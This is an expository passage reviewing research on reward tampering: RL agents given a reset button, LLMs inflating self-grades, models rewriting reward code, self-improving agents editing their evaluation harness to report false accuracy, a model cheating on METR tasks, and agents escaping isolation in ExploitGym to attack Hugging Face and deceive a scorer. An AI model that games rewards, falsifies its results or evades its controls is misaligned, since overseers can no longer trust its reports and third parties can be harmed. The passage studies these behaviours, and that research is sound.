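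Like the cleaning robot's arm, the larger battery is a capability gain that can be described as either a larger set of policies or a change in dynamics, since an attempt to clean a second room used to fail and now succeeds. The policy description also covers gains in planning, and it makes it natural to consider limiting which policies the agent can find. The dynamics description is more informative about the data, because it identifies which transitions were missing in training and therefore which demonstrations would have distinguished the reward functions.

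*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a partial link between the two descriptions. If a change in dynamics reverses the ranking of two policies under a fixed reward function, then some other reward function reverses their ranking under the old dynamics. One such function rewards each state-action pair according to how much more often the policy that should rank higher visits it than the other policy does. This reward function doesn't have to fit any training data, so the theorem can't replace the results on reward ambiguity.

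The converse fails if the reward depends only on the action. Suppose one reward function rewards pressing a red button and another rewards pressing a blue one. Their best policies differ, but no change in what the buttons do will alter either policy. Similarly, a cleaning robot that earns reward for running its brush, whatever the result, has no reason to cover a sensor, but it also has no reason to check whether the floor is clean. Marklund and colleagues call rewards for actions "deontological" and rewards for outcomes "consequentialist". They point out that designers need outcome rewards if they want an agent to do things that people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer.

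For a fixed reward function with values between 0 and 1, the same paper on world models also limits how much a small change in dynamics can matter. Let δ be the largest shift in the probabilities of the next states for any action, and let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the planning horizon. If the old dynamics favour one policy over another by more than

h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ),

the new dynamics can't favour the other policy by more than this amount. With δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.83 at a horizon of 10, where the highest possible return is 10. At a horizon of 100, it is about 50 out of 100. In the worst case, a small gain in ability therefore matters far more to an agent that plans far ahead. The theorem of Skalse and Abate, in which even a tiny change can have an extreme effect, doesn't contradict this, because it compares different reward functions and puts no limit on their size.

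Even a gradual gain in capability can change behaviour suddenly. Suppose the robot has signal reward and each attempt to hang the cloth over the sensor succeeds with probability q. An attempt is worth 9.95 if it succeeds and, at the point where the robot is indifferent, 7.15 if it fails. The resulting inequality is the same as for the robot that was unsure of its reward, with q in place of p. The robot cleans at every step if its success rate is below about 30%. Just above that rate, it keeps trying to cover the sensor, and its outcome return falls from 8 to about −0.1.

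### A reward function for outcomes that nobody has foreseen

Marklund and colleagues study how much a designer would have to specify in advance to keep a very capable agent safe. In their model, the designer fixes a reward function without knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. The agent then learns how the environment works and maximises that function. Similarly, the cleaning robot's designer has to assign the correct reward to a covered sensor before anyone knows about the arm.

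They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. An untrained humanoid robot knows nothing about its environment, so it falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward function might rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants. The threshold for catastrophe lies between the values of these two results. To stay above it, the designer's reward function must carry at least

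D/p

bits of information about the true reward. D measures how far the threshold lies above what an agent could expect from maximising an unrelated reward function. p is the highest attainability of any outcome, averaged over possible environments.

The division by p is needed because any given good outcome may turn out to be impossible. The designer has to keep adding fallbacks until the list probably includes a good outcome that the agent can reach. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the list needs about a million entries.

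The required size of the reward function depends heavily on D. If the threshold is 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the formula's figure for an unrelated reward function is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a million, the reward function then needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues arrive at a far larger amount for a coding agent because they suppose that specifying a single acceptable outcome might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. Their pessimism therefore depends on an estimate of how rare acceptable outcomes are, which the theorem doesn't provide.

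Assuming that rewards are independent across outcomes also makes the task harder than it may be in practice. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, so the designer specifies only one value per group. They argue that this would help little, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. Their supporting calculation assumes that policies have deterministic results and that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable.

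A less capable agent can be useful even with a poor reward function. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can provide, some reward function leads to a better result than the best policy chosen in ignorance, if the agent is penalized by the right amount for moving away from such policies. The theorem requires that some of these policies really are better than others, and it doesn't specify how large the penalty should be.

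The designer needs so much information because they must specify everything in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer could instead keep updating the reward function while the agent acts. An owner who found the cloth on the sensor could then supply the missing entry. But this works only if the agent allows the correction. In Everitt and colleagues' analysis, an agent that foresees changes to its reward function may have an incentive to prevent them.

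## Experiments that give small learning agents a tampering action

The formal models describe agents that find the best policy for their reward. Learning algorithms often find a different policy, so their behavior when tampering becomes possible is worth testing. One way to test this is to train agents with the same reward function twice, once with a tampering action and once without. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) and *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) both use this design. Both are single-author preprints from November 2026 that use one learning algorithm on small simulated grids, so other researchers should replicate them before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

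### A button that relieves every need

In the first study, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal after t steps earns a task reward of 1 − 0.9t/640. An untrained agent rarely reaches the goal by chance, so the agent also earns a second reward for relieving three internal "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open or close doors.

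Each need is a number between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step and falls when the agent takes the matching action. The "drive" is the sum of the three squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The agent's reward at each step is the amount by which its drive has fallen. Picking up the key at the start would take one need from 0.5 to 0 and give a reward of 0.25.

The tampering action sets all three needs to 0 at once. Metoyer assigned it to one of the agent's seven ordinary actions, which otherwise does nothing in this task. Similarly, the cleaning robot's button did nothing until the robot got its arm. The list of actions and the reward formula stay the same, and only the transitions change.

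Metoyer tried two growth rates for the needs and two versions of PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with 20 runs for each combination. The agent learned to solve the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, where the agent has to find a key, open a locked door and pick up a ball, it succeeded in all 20 runs without the reset and in none of the 20 with it.

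Agents with resettable needs did even worse than agents with no needs. In the same setting, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal solved the door-and-key task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with needs and a reset solved it in 1 of 20.

Charging the agent for each press restored the task:

| Price per press | Runs that solved the task | Share of steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
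| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

Metoyer wrote down his predictions before each round of training, and expected only about 3 of 20 runs to succeed at a penalty of 0.1. Of his 23 hypotheses, 9 failed, and he reports them all. But he didn't post the predictions publicly at the time, so readers have to take his word for when he made them.

### The best policy presses once or twice and reaches the goal

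The agents' reward function favours solving the task, even with the reset, so their behaviour doesn't show that they preferred easy relief to the task.

The rewards for relief add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, because every value in between is added once and subtracted once. The drive starts at 0.75 and can't fall below 0, so the agent can get at most 0.75 from relief, however often it presses. Discounting doesn't raise this limit. An agent that never reaches the goal therefore gets at most 0.75 in total.

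Metoyer compared this limit with what an agent can get by solving the task. On each of 200 sampled layouts, pressing once or twice and then taking the shortest route to the goal returned at least 1.46. The trained agents returned about 0.7, less than half as much. Metoyer did this calculation after the experiments, and it assumes an agent that sees the whole grid, whereas the trained agents see only a small area in front of them. Still, they could clearly have scored much higher on their own reward.

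The reward for relief is almost potential shaping, with the potential equal to minus the drive. With γ = 0.99, it differs from true shaping only by a penalty of 1% of the drive at each step and the whole remaining drive at the last step. Potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged under any dynamics, so in theory connecting the button should hardly matter. This held for the best policy on a smaller grid that Metoyer could solve exactly, where free presses raised the highest possible return by only 0.012 or 0.048, depending on how fast the needs grew. For the learning agents, however, the same change made the difference between 71 successes and 2.

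The failed agents hadn't really learned to tamper either, and their behaviour stayed close to random. They usually reached the key (in 73–92% of episodes) but rarely opened the door (in 14–17%). In the two settings with slowly growing needs, the trained agents pressed the button less often than an agent choosing at random among seven actions, which would press it on 14% of steps.

Metoyer suggests an untested explanation. A random agent presses about 91 times in 640 steps, which keeps its needs low and earns it nearly the whole 0.75, so it has little left to gain from relief. The frequent small rewards for pressing may then mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. Of the 80 runs with the reset, 79 reached the goal at some point, half of them within about the first 27,000 of 2 million training steps. But of the 77 runs that reached it and later failed, only 7 had started to learn the task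 before their success rate fell.

The reset also makes the needs useless as a guide to the goal. Without it, an agent has to pick up the key and open the door to relieve two of its needs, and both steps bring it closer to the goal, but the reset lets it relieve them anywhere.

The effect of the penalty for pressing fits this account. On the smaller grid, at the slower growth rate, the best policy stops pressing when the penalty exceeds 0.0114 per press. At a penalty of 0.01, an agent that presses at random loses a discounted total of about 0.14, so it keeps most of what it earns from relief. At a penalty of 0.1, it loses about 1.4, nearly twice the most it can earn from relief. That may be why the results changed so sharply between these two penalties, though Metoyer tested none in between.

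Agents can also go wrong in this way without a reset. When needs grew by 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 runs settled into picking things up and putting them down, or opening and closing the door. In recordings of similar agents whose needs grew even faster, the habit relieved one need while the other two stayed near their maximum, and the total reward from relief was below −1. The habit did not last in the second task, and it disappeared from the first when Metoyer turned off a step in PPO that rescales the learning signal. He tried no other learning algorithm and didn't vary the setting that controls how strongly PPO favours random behaviour, though that setting could matter a great deal here.

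### What this means for an argument about optimal behaviour

According to the third step of the argument about capability gains, a gain does harm if it gives the candidate reward functions different optimal policies. In Metoyer's experiment, the candidates are the task reward alone and the task reward plus relief. With the button connected, their optimal policies differ by only a press or two, and both reach the goal. The gain is harmless judged by these policies, but nearly every run failed. Comparing optimal policies can therefore miss some of the harm a new action does.

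The stricter hackability test by Skalse and colleagues, which compares all pairs of policies, does detect the problem. Suppose one agent reaches the goal in one episode out of ten, and in the other nine ends up with all three needs at 1. Ignoring discounting, each failed episode earns 0.75 − 3 = −2.25, and the successful one earns at most 1.75, so the average is at most −1.85. An agent that keeps pressing and never reaches the goal earns 0.75. The pressing agent therefore gets a much higher training reward, although the other agent is better at the task. An algorithm that improves a policy in small steps has to get past many such comparisons before it finds the best policy.

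However, the experiment doesn't confirm the original argument, which concerns an agent that behaves well in training and then competently pursues the wrong goal. Metoyer's agents pursued no goal competently, and they failed during training, where a designer would notice. An argument about optimal behaviour can also overstate the danger, since an agent may never find the policy that exploits its reward. In the traffic simulation by Pan and colleagues, agents with small networks could have exploited the reward by stopping on the ramp, but they never learned to.

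### A reward selected where no reset existed

Metoyer designed the rewards in the first study himself. In the second, he had a computer search for a reward that helps agents learn, then tested that reward with a reset that had not existed during the search.

Each candidate reward has four needs, tied to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. The search adjusts how much each need counts, how far the matching event relieves it and how fast it grows back. Metoyer scored 240 candidates by training agents with them on two tasks, which took 1,440 training runs. Re-testing the best candidates took another 120. The reward function he selected rewards the first pickup, the first drop and the first use of a door or box in each episode, and continues to reward new views.

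He then trained agents from scratch with this reward on the door-and-key task, in 20 runs with the reset and 20 without. The share of episodes solved, averaged over all of training, was 0.829 without the reset and 0.136 with it. Agents with only the task reward had averaged 0.286, although in runs with different random seeds. All 20 runs without the reset had learned the task by the end, compared with 4 of the 20 with it. This time, before the search began, Metoyer published a timestamped rule that he would predict a collapse if the selected reward gave a positive amount for pressing at the first step. It did, which settled the prediction before he trained any agents with the reset.

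The failure again seems to come from the learning. The new reward gives at most 0.64 per episode for relief. Solving a typical layout takes 17 steps, so an agent that pressed once and then walked to the goal would get about 0.64 + 0.82 = 1.46. The agents with the reset got 0.637 per episode from relief, nearly the maximum, but mostly missed the goal. Towards the end of training they pressed on 7.9% of steps, again less often than a random agent would.

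The second study is closer to reward ambiguity than the first. The search could not test whether a candidate would still work with a reset, because no reset existed. Metoyer also ran a second, purely random search, which produced a reward that did about as well on the two training tasks, with no statistically clear difference. But the reward he tested with the reset gives 0.64 for a press at the first step, while the other gives about 0.18. He didn't test the other with the reset, so it isn't clear whether a smaller reward for pressing would have protected the agents.

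The selected reward did help on a new task, a larger set of rooms that the search had never used. Agents with this reward averaged 0.457 there, compared with 0.004 for agents with only the task reward. A designer who saw that result might reasonably have concluded that the reward was robust, but it failed when the agents got a new action in a familiar layout.

### Earlier experiments with more capable agents

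Pan and colleagues tested flawed rewards on agents of differing ability in their traffic simulation and three other environments. These were simulations of an epidemic and of diabetes treatment, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river and shoots at enemies. In all four, they varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. The table shows what happened as the networks grew.

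| Environment | Flawed rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The experiments varied three other kinds of ability, each in one environment. In Riverraid, longer training first raised both the flawed and true rewards, then lowered the true reward. In the epidemic environment, testing more of the population slightly lowered the true reward.

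Pan and colleagues' traffic experiment comes closest to adding an action. They gave the agent increasingly fine control by rounding the car's acceleration less and less coarsely, and the true reward fell while the flawed reward stayed about the same. Unlike the cleaning robot, which covers its sensor because that earns more signal reward, the traffic agents earned no more flawed reward from their new options, so they seem to have moved between policies that score about equally well on it.

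How bad some of these failures are depends on the chosen "true" reward. In the epidemic simulation, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because people may resent restrictions while few are visibly ill, and the flawed reward omitted this political effect. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, making treatment more expensive. Many patients would be happy with that. The traffic agent that never merges onto the highway is a much clearer failure.

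The sudden drops matter for monitoring because they were hard to predict from tests of smaller networks. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted smaller agent. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50%. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one of five tests, although one that did badly on a traffic test scored 88% on the epidemic test.

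### Agents that meet a tampering opportunity after pretraining

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) let their agents learn the task in safe versions of four grid worlds, with no opportunity to cheat, before moving them to the full versions. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, for example, rocks count −1 and diamonds +1. The full version adds a switch that makes the agent receive +10 for each rock, although the designers still want diamonds.

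Three simulated robots need no safe version because their tampering opportunities are rare:

- An arm that should reach for a target gets a bonus of 50 if it stays in one small region for 15 steps in a row.
- A four-legged robot gets a large bonus if it runs fast and hits the ground hard enough to disturb its motion sensor.
- A running robot gets a bonus if its front end dips close to the ground at high speed, where its speed sensor fails.

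Robots that move at random almost never meet these conditions, so data from random movement contain practically no tampering.

The method has the agent judge new experiences by its present values, an idea that Everitt and colleagues had studied in theory. From its early experience, the agent learns a reward model, which predicts the reward of each action, and a value function, which predicts later rewards. If a new reward differs clearly from the prediction, the agent does the following:

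1. It makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It simulates how each copy would behave and scores the behaviour with its present reward model and value function.
3. If the copy that used the new experience scores lower, the agent discards that experience.

Suppose the agent has pressed the switch and received +10 for a rock. The copy that learns from this will collect rocks. The current reward model still gives a rock −1, so that copy scores badly and the agent ignores the +10. But if the agent finds a shorter way to the diamonds, the copy that learns from this route scores higher, so the agent accepts the experience.

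The training in step 1 is essential. When Opryshko and colleagues compared policies before and after a single learning update, the check didn't reliably prevent tampering. One update hardly changes an agent's behaviour, and by the time the behaviour has changed, the reward model has already learned to assign value to the bonus.

Across all seven tasks, with ten runs each, agents with this check did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents learned to exploit the flaws. The robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train. The agents also need some early experience free of tampering. In one grid world, 300 training steps in the safe version were enough in every run, but without any such steps, the method gave no protection.

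The result most relevant to the argument about capability gains is a comparison in an appendix, where Opryshko and colleagues removed the check and froze the reward model at the end of pretraining. The agent kept learning how to act, with the full set of opportunities, but used the frozen model's predictions instead of the rewards it received. Its reward function was therefore fixed before it could tamper. In five of the seven tasks, it did as well as agents trained on the true reward.

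This is encouraging, because the early data didn't contain the right reward for tampering. But in all five tasks, tampering changed the reward the agent received while its observations stayed accurate. The frozen model could still detect rocks and diamonds, and it had never been trained on the +10 reward.

Tomato Watering differs because tampering gives the reward model itself false input, as the cloth over the sensor does. The agent should water tomatoes, but if it steps into a bucket, every cell looks to it like a watered tomato. With the frozen model, the agent's apparent score rose well above anything it could truly have achieved, while its true performance fell. The full method succeeded in this task only because Opryshko and colleagues gave it a simulation that tracked the true state of the tomatoes. They therefore consider a direct comparison between the two methods unfair, though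 the frozen model still failed.

The other failure came in a grid world where the shortest path crosses a forbidden cell. In the safe version, a supervisor is always present and punishes the agent for entering the cell. In the full version, the supervisor is absent half the time. The early data fit "avoid the cell" and "avoid the cell while someone is watching" equally well. Nine of ten runs with the frozen model did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. However, an agent that had learned to avoid the cell only under supervision would have collected plenty of observed reward, and these agents didn't. Opryshko and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward model was just inaccurate, so the result isn't good evidence that the agents had learned to avoid the cell only when watched.

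### An ability that arrives after the goal has formed

Most of these agents trained with the new ability and were still learning what to do when they used it, whereas the argument concerns an agent whose goal has already formed. Metoyer's agents had the reset from their first step, and Pan and colleagues' agents had their larger networks or finer controls throughout. Opryshko and colleagues' ordinary agents learned the task first, but they then kept training with the flawed reward, so they could have learned a new goal.

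If Metoyer's explanation is right, the reset button would do much less damage if he connected it after the agent had learned the door-and-key task rather than before. An agent that has learned the task without the reset already gets a return of around 1.4. Drifting into random pressing would cut that to about 0.7, so further training should push the agent back towards the goal. He could easily check this by continuing his existing runs with the button connected.

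The agents with frozen reward models come closest to the situation in the argument, since their reward function was fixed before they could tamper. (The ant with disabled legs also kept a learned reward, but it had lost abilities.) But Opryshko and colleagues didn't set out to measure which of the compatible reward functions each model had learned. A more direct test could use the cleaning room:

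1. Train many reward models, with different random seeds, on data from the room while the button does nothing. Each model sees both the room and the sensor reading, which always agree.
2. Before connecting the button, ask each model what it would pay for a step that ends with a dirty room and a cloth on the sensor. Apart from effort penalties, the answer is that model's λ, the weight on the sensor reading.
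3. Query the other states too, and compute the best policy for each learned reward with a working arm. If the models agree with the original example everywhere else, the prediction is that the robot will cover the sensor when λ is above 0.805 and keep cleaning when it is below.
4. Freeze the reward models and connect the button. Let each robot find out what the button does, without giving it any new rewards, and then let it plan again.

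The share of models with λ above the threshold would measure how often ordinary training selects a dangerous candidate, which the worst-case theorems do not determine. If robots with a high λ covered the sensor and the others kept cleaning, this would support the argument as applied to agents with a learned reward model. If robots with a low λ also stopped cleaning, the cause would be their learning or planning, as it was in Metoyer's study.

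Two comparison groups would help interpret the results. In the first, the button would hang the cloth beside the sensor, to show whether robots simply react to anything new. In the second, the sensor would sometimes fail during training while the rewards followed the true state of the room. Models in the second group should learn a λ near 0, and their robots should leave the sensor alone.

This test needs an agent that keeps its reward model separate from its knowledge of the world. Metoyer's agents have no such separation, because a single network maps what they see to what they do. If he froze a trained network and then connected the button, the network would choose actions as before, so in two of his four settings it would almost never press the button. To find out what an agent pursues with this test, a researcher would need one that can use new information without further training, as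 language models can.

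## Evidence from language models that can influence their own score

A language model that grades its own work can get a higher score by doing better work or by giving itself a better grade. Developers already use models' judgements of their own output in training, so it matters which of the two a model learns.

### A self-grade with and without a reward attached

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, expect tampering when an agent can influence the measurement that determines its reward, keeps that influence from round to round, and can get more reward by manipulation than by any honest work. Their proof covers a simple case in which a tampering action always brings the maximum reward of 1 and honest actions bring at most r < 1. Each honest action then gives up at least 1 − r in reward, whatever the discount rate. When the cloth carried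 a penalty of 1, the cleaning robot had to value future reward enough to make up for it, but an inflated grade brings more reward immediately, so even an agent that ignores the future would choose it.

Africa and Ting then trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three set-ups:

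- **Control:** the model answers, and an external score for the answer is its reward.
- **Honest:** the model answers and then grades itself between 0 and 1, but the external score is still its reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model gets the same prompts as in Honest, but its own grade is its reward.

Honest and Selfgrade differ only in whether the model's grade affects its score. It does in Selfgrade, but in Honest a high grade has no effect, like pressing the cleaning robot's dead button. Comparing Selfgrade only with Control would not have been enough, because models may overrate their work whenever they are asked to grade it, even if the grade doesn't affect their score.

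This happened with the summaries. Africa and Ting measure "grade inflation" as the average grade minus the average accuracy. It was about 0.55 in Honest, where a high grade brought no reward, and about 0.92 in Selfgrade. Llama's reward in Selfgrade rose to around 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of 0.20 in Control.

Connecting the grade to the reward therefore added about 0.37 to the inflation, only part of which came from higher grades. If accuracy in Honest was also about 0.20, the average grade there was about 0.75. The connection would then have raised the grade by roughly 0.22 and lowered accuracy by 0.15. Nothing in Selfgrade rewarded a good answer, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that the model gave up reward for answering well to get more by inflating its grade.

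The effect was much weaker on film reviews, where inflation in Selfgrade was about 0.20. In arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suspect that models inflate more when it is unclear what a good answer is. Another, simpler explanation is that grades stop at 1, so inflation can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy, which is 0.25 for a model that is right 75% of the time.

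Because the two set-ups are otherwise identical, the experiment isolates the effect of control over the reward. It supports the claim that a language model will learn to tamper if its training rewards the signal. But it doesn't test reward ambiguity, because Selfgrade rewarded the signal from the first round. The models are also small, and writing a higher number is one of the easiest forms of tampering. Larger models can score well on a flawed measure without such training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports that GPT-5-mini collected an observed reward of 13.3 but a true reward of 3.4 in a text version of the tomato-watering grid, although the prompts didn't explain the task.

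### From gaming a task to rewriting the reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) studied whether models that had learned milder kinds of gaming would go further on their own. They trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Then they gave the models a chance to rewrite the code that computed their reward, which the models had never been trained to do. The models tampered with their reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%.

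In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) review 19 studies, including this experiment. They stress that the tampering persisted after the researchers retrained the models not to game the earlier tasks, and after training for harmlessness. But they rate the evidence on reward hacking as only "weakly plausible", partly because ordinary training may never contain such an artificial series of tasks. The rating grades the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability.

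The experiment resembles the argument about capability gains in that the new option became available after training. However, the earlier tasks had rewarded gaming, so the training data favoured signal reward over outcome reward and weren't ambiguous between them. The result shows that a habit of gaming occasionally extends to a new kind of tampering. It doesn't show what a model does after training in which the two rewards always agreed.

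### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that aims for a high grade and a model that aims for what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish the two by changing the model's beliefs about the grader, without giving it any new action.

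Højmark and colleagues train two copies of the same model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. Both copies then get a coding task that they can complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If the model follows the grader, the first copy will break the promise more often, and if it follows the leadership, the second copy will. The researchers train the models on these claims instead of putting them in the prompt, where a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

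They applied the method to checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through training, came from a run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
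| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference is more informative than the separate percentages, because both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect this happened because all the documents talk about honesty.

The same trend appeared on 14 coding evaluations in which the conflict was over style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or developers, though the trend's strength varied between evaluations. When the documents described conflicts between other parties, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage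 points.

Of the language model experiments here, this one bears most directly on the last step of the argument, that the danger depends on whether training favours an unintended reward function. Something in this training run did push the model towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues suggest this happened because working out what the grader rewards scores well in many different environments. A designer who looked only at tasks where the grader was right would not have noticed the change.

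The result may not carry over to the models people use, which also get safety training. Højmark and colleagues regard reward-seeking as dependent on the situation, so a model may follow the grader when writing code but not in ordinary conversation. Their measure also gives the same result whether a model seeks a good grade for its own sake or as a means to something else. The test may become harder to run on newer models. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code the user preferred.

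### Agents that edit their own evaluation code

Some agents can change the program that scores them. A language model agent runs inside a "harness", the software that calls the model, provides its tools and memory, and often measures its results. A self-improving agent rewrites parts of its harness, tests the new version, keeps it if the results are good, and repeats.

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) searched the records of self-improving agents for edits that make an agent look better without improving it, or that break rules such as limits on which data it may use. In their opening example, two lines in a long, mostly harmless edit replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it.

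They classify each case by where it occurs and what it violates. An edit can affect how the system runs a version, evaluates it, selects versions, records results, or passes material to later rounds. It can violate any of seven obligations:

- Measurements support the conclusions drawn from them.
- Records match what happened.
- Computations and decisions follow the agreed procedure.
- The agent stays within its access rights.
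- Protected files and data stay intact.
- Each result carries the correct source and version.
- Nothing that the evaluation requires is missing.

The false accuracy of 1.0 is a recording case in which the record doesn't match what happened. Neither label depends on the agent's intentions or on whether the edit helped it, so an honest programming mistake can count as tampering.

Real edits don't come with verified labels, so Wang and colleagues first tested possible auditors on planted edits. They had a language model insert pairs of edits into real records, where both edits had the same apparent purpose but only one was tampering and the other was harmless. They then chose GPT-5.6 Luna as an inexpensive auditor. It found 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. The next table shows what it found in the public records of five systems.

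| System | What it changes | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best agent (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Agent designs | 84.6% | 1.12 | Not known |
| AFlow | Workflows | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| DGM | Coding agents | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| HyperAgents | Agents and the method that improves them | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| ScientistOne | Its workspace, but not its harness | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |

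The percentages are probably less reliable than they look. If the auditor wrongly flags each harmless edit with a probability of 6.3%, it will flag something in 48% of changes that consist of ten harmless edits. Ordinary edits should cause fewer false alarms than the planted harmless edits, which closely resembled tampering, and Wang and colleagues checked a sample of the auditor's findings by hand. But some of the gap between AFlow and HyperAgents could still reflect the size of their changes. The auditor also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, which would make the percentages too low.

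In DGM and HyperAgents, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the best agent after 80 to 100 iterations. Each version inherits its parent's code, so faults accumulate unless something removes them, even if tampering gives a version no advantage. Showing that selection favours tampering would require comparing the ancestors of the best agents with the versions the system discarded.

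Early tampering can do more damage than late tampering, because a change to the evaluation code can affect which later versions survive. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation. None of this requires an agent that pursues a high score, since a system that keeps high-scoring versions may also keep an edit that inflates the score by accident. The audit therefore shows that agents with access to their own harness often make changes that could corrupt the measurement, but can't show which reward function, if any, the underlying model follows.

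### A test result that depends on how cheating counts

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the result depends on how one treats the runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

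| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks, and only five of the 228 tasks in the test suite take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR believes the model is not far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark scores and the general trend.

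The highest estimate counts every task scored as a success, including those where the model cheated, and the lowest, 11.3 hours, counts only tasks solved as intended. Neither measures what the model would have done if cheating had been impossible. It might have solved some of those tasks properly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low, or it might have cheated only where it would otherwise have failed. METR could find out by fixing the flawed tasks and running them again.

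METR focused its tests on what the model can do rather than why it cheats, and believes the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often the model cheats. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies. It would be more concerned if a future model showed much less of this behaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post, though METR says they didn't change its conclusions.

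### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

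The agents already had a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, so they put a great deal of work into trying to pass this check by deception. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym ran no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they had.

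An agent's behaviour can depend heavily on its beliefs about the scorer rather than on the scorer itself. The o3 checkpoints kept or broke their promises depending on what they had read about the grader, and the ExploitGym agents acted on what they had read about the test. A robot that wrongly believed a second sensor was monitoring the room might try to cover that one too.

Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit well with optimising signal reward, which is what they first appear to be doing. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, to collect information for the others. Many of these volunteers had little to lose, because they had little of their budget left or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, but an agent that cared only about its own score would also have had nothing to gain. In their written reasoning, the agents said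 they were joining the attack because it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. One researcher pointed out to METR that the agents' training had included some cooperation with other agents, but METR's remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

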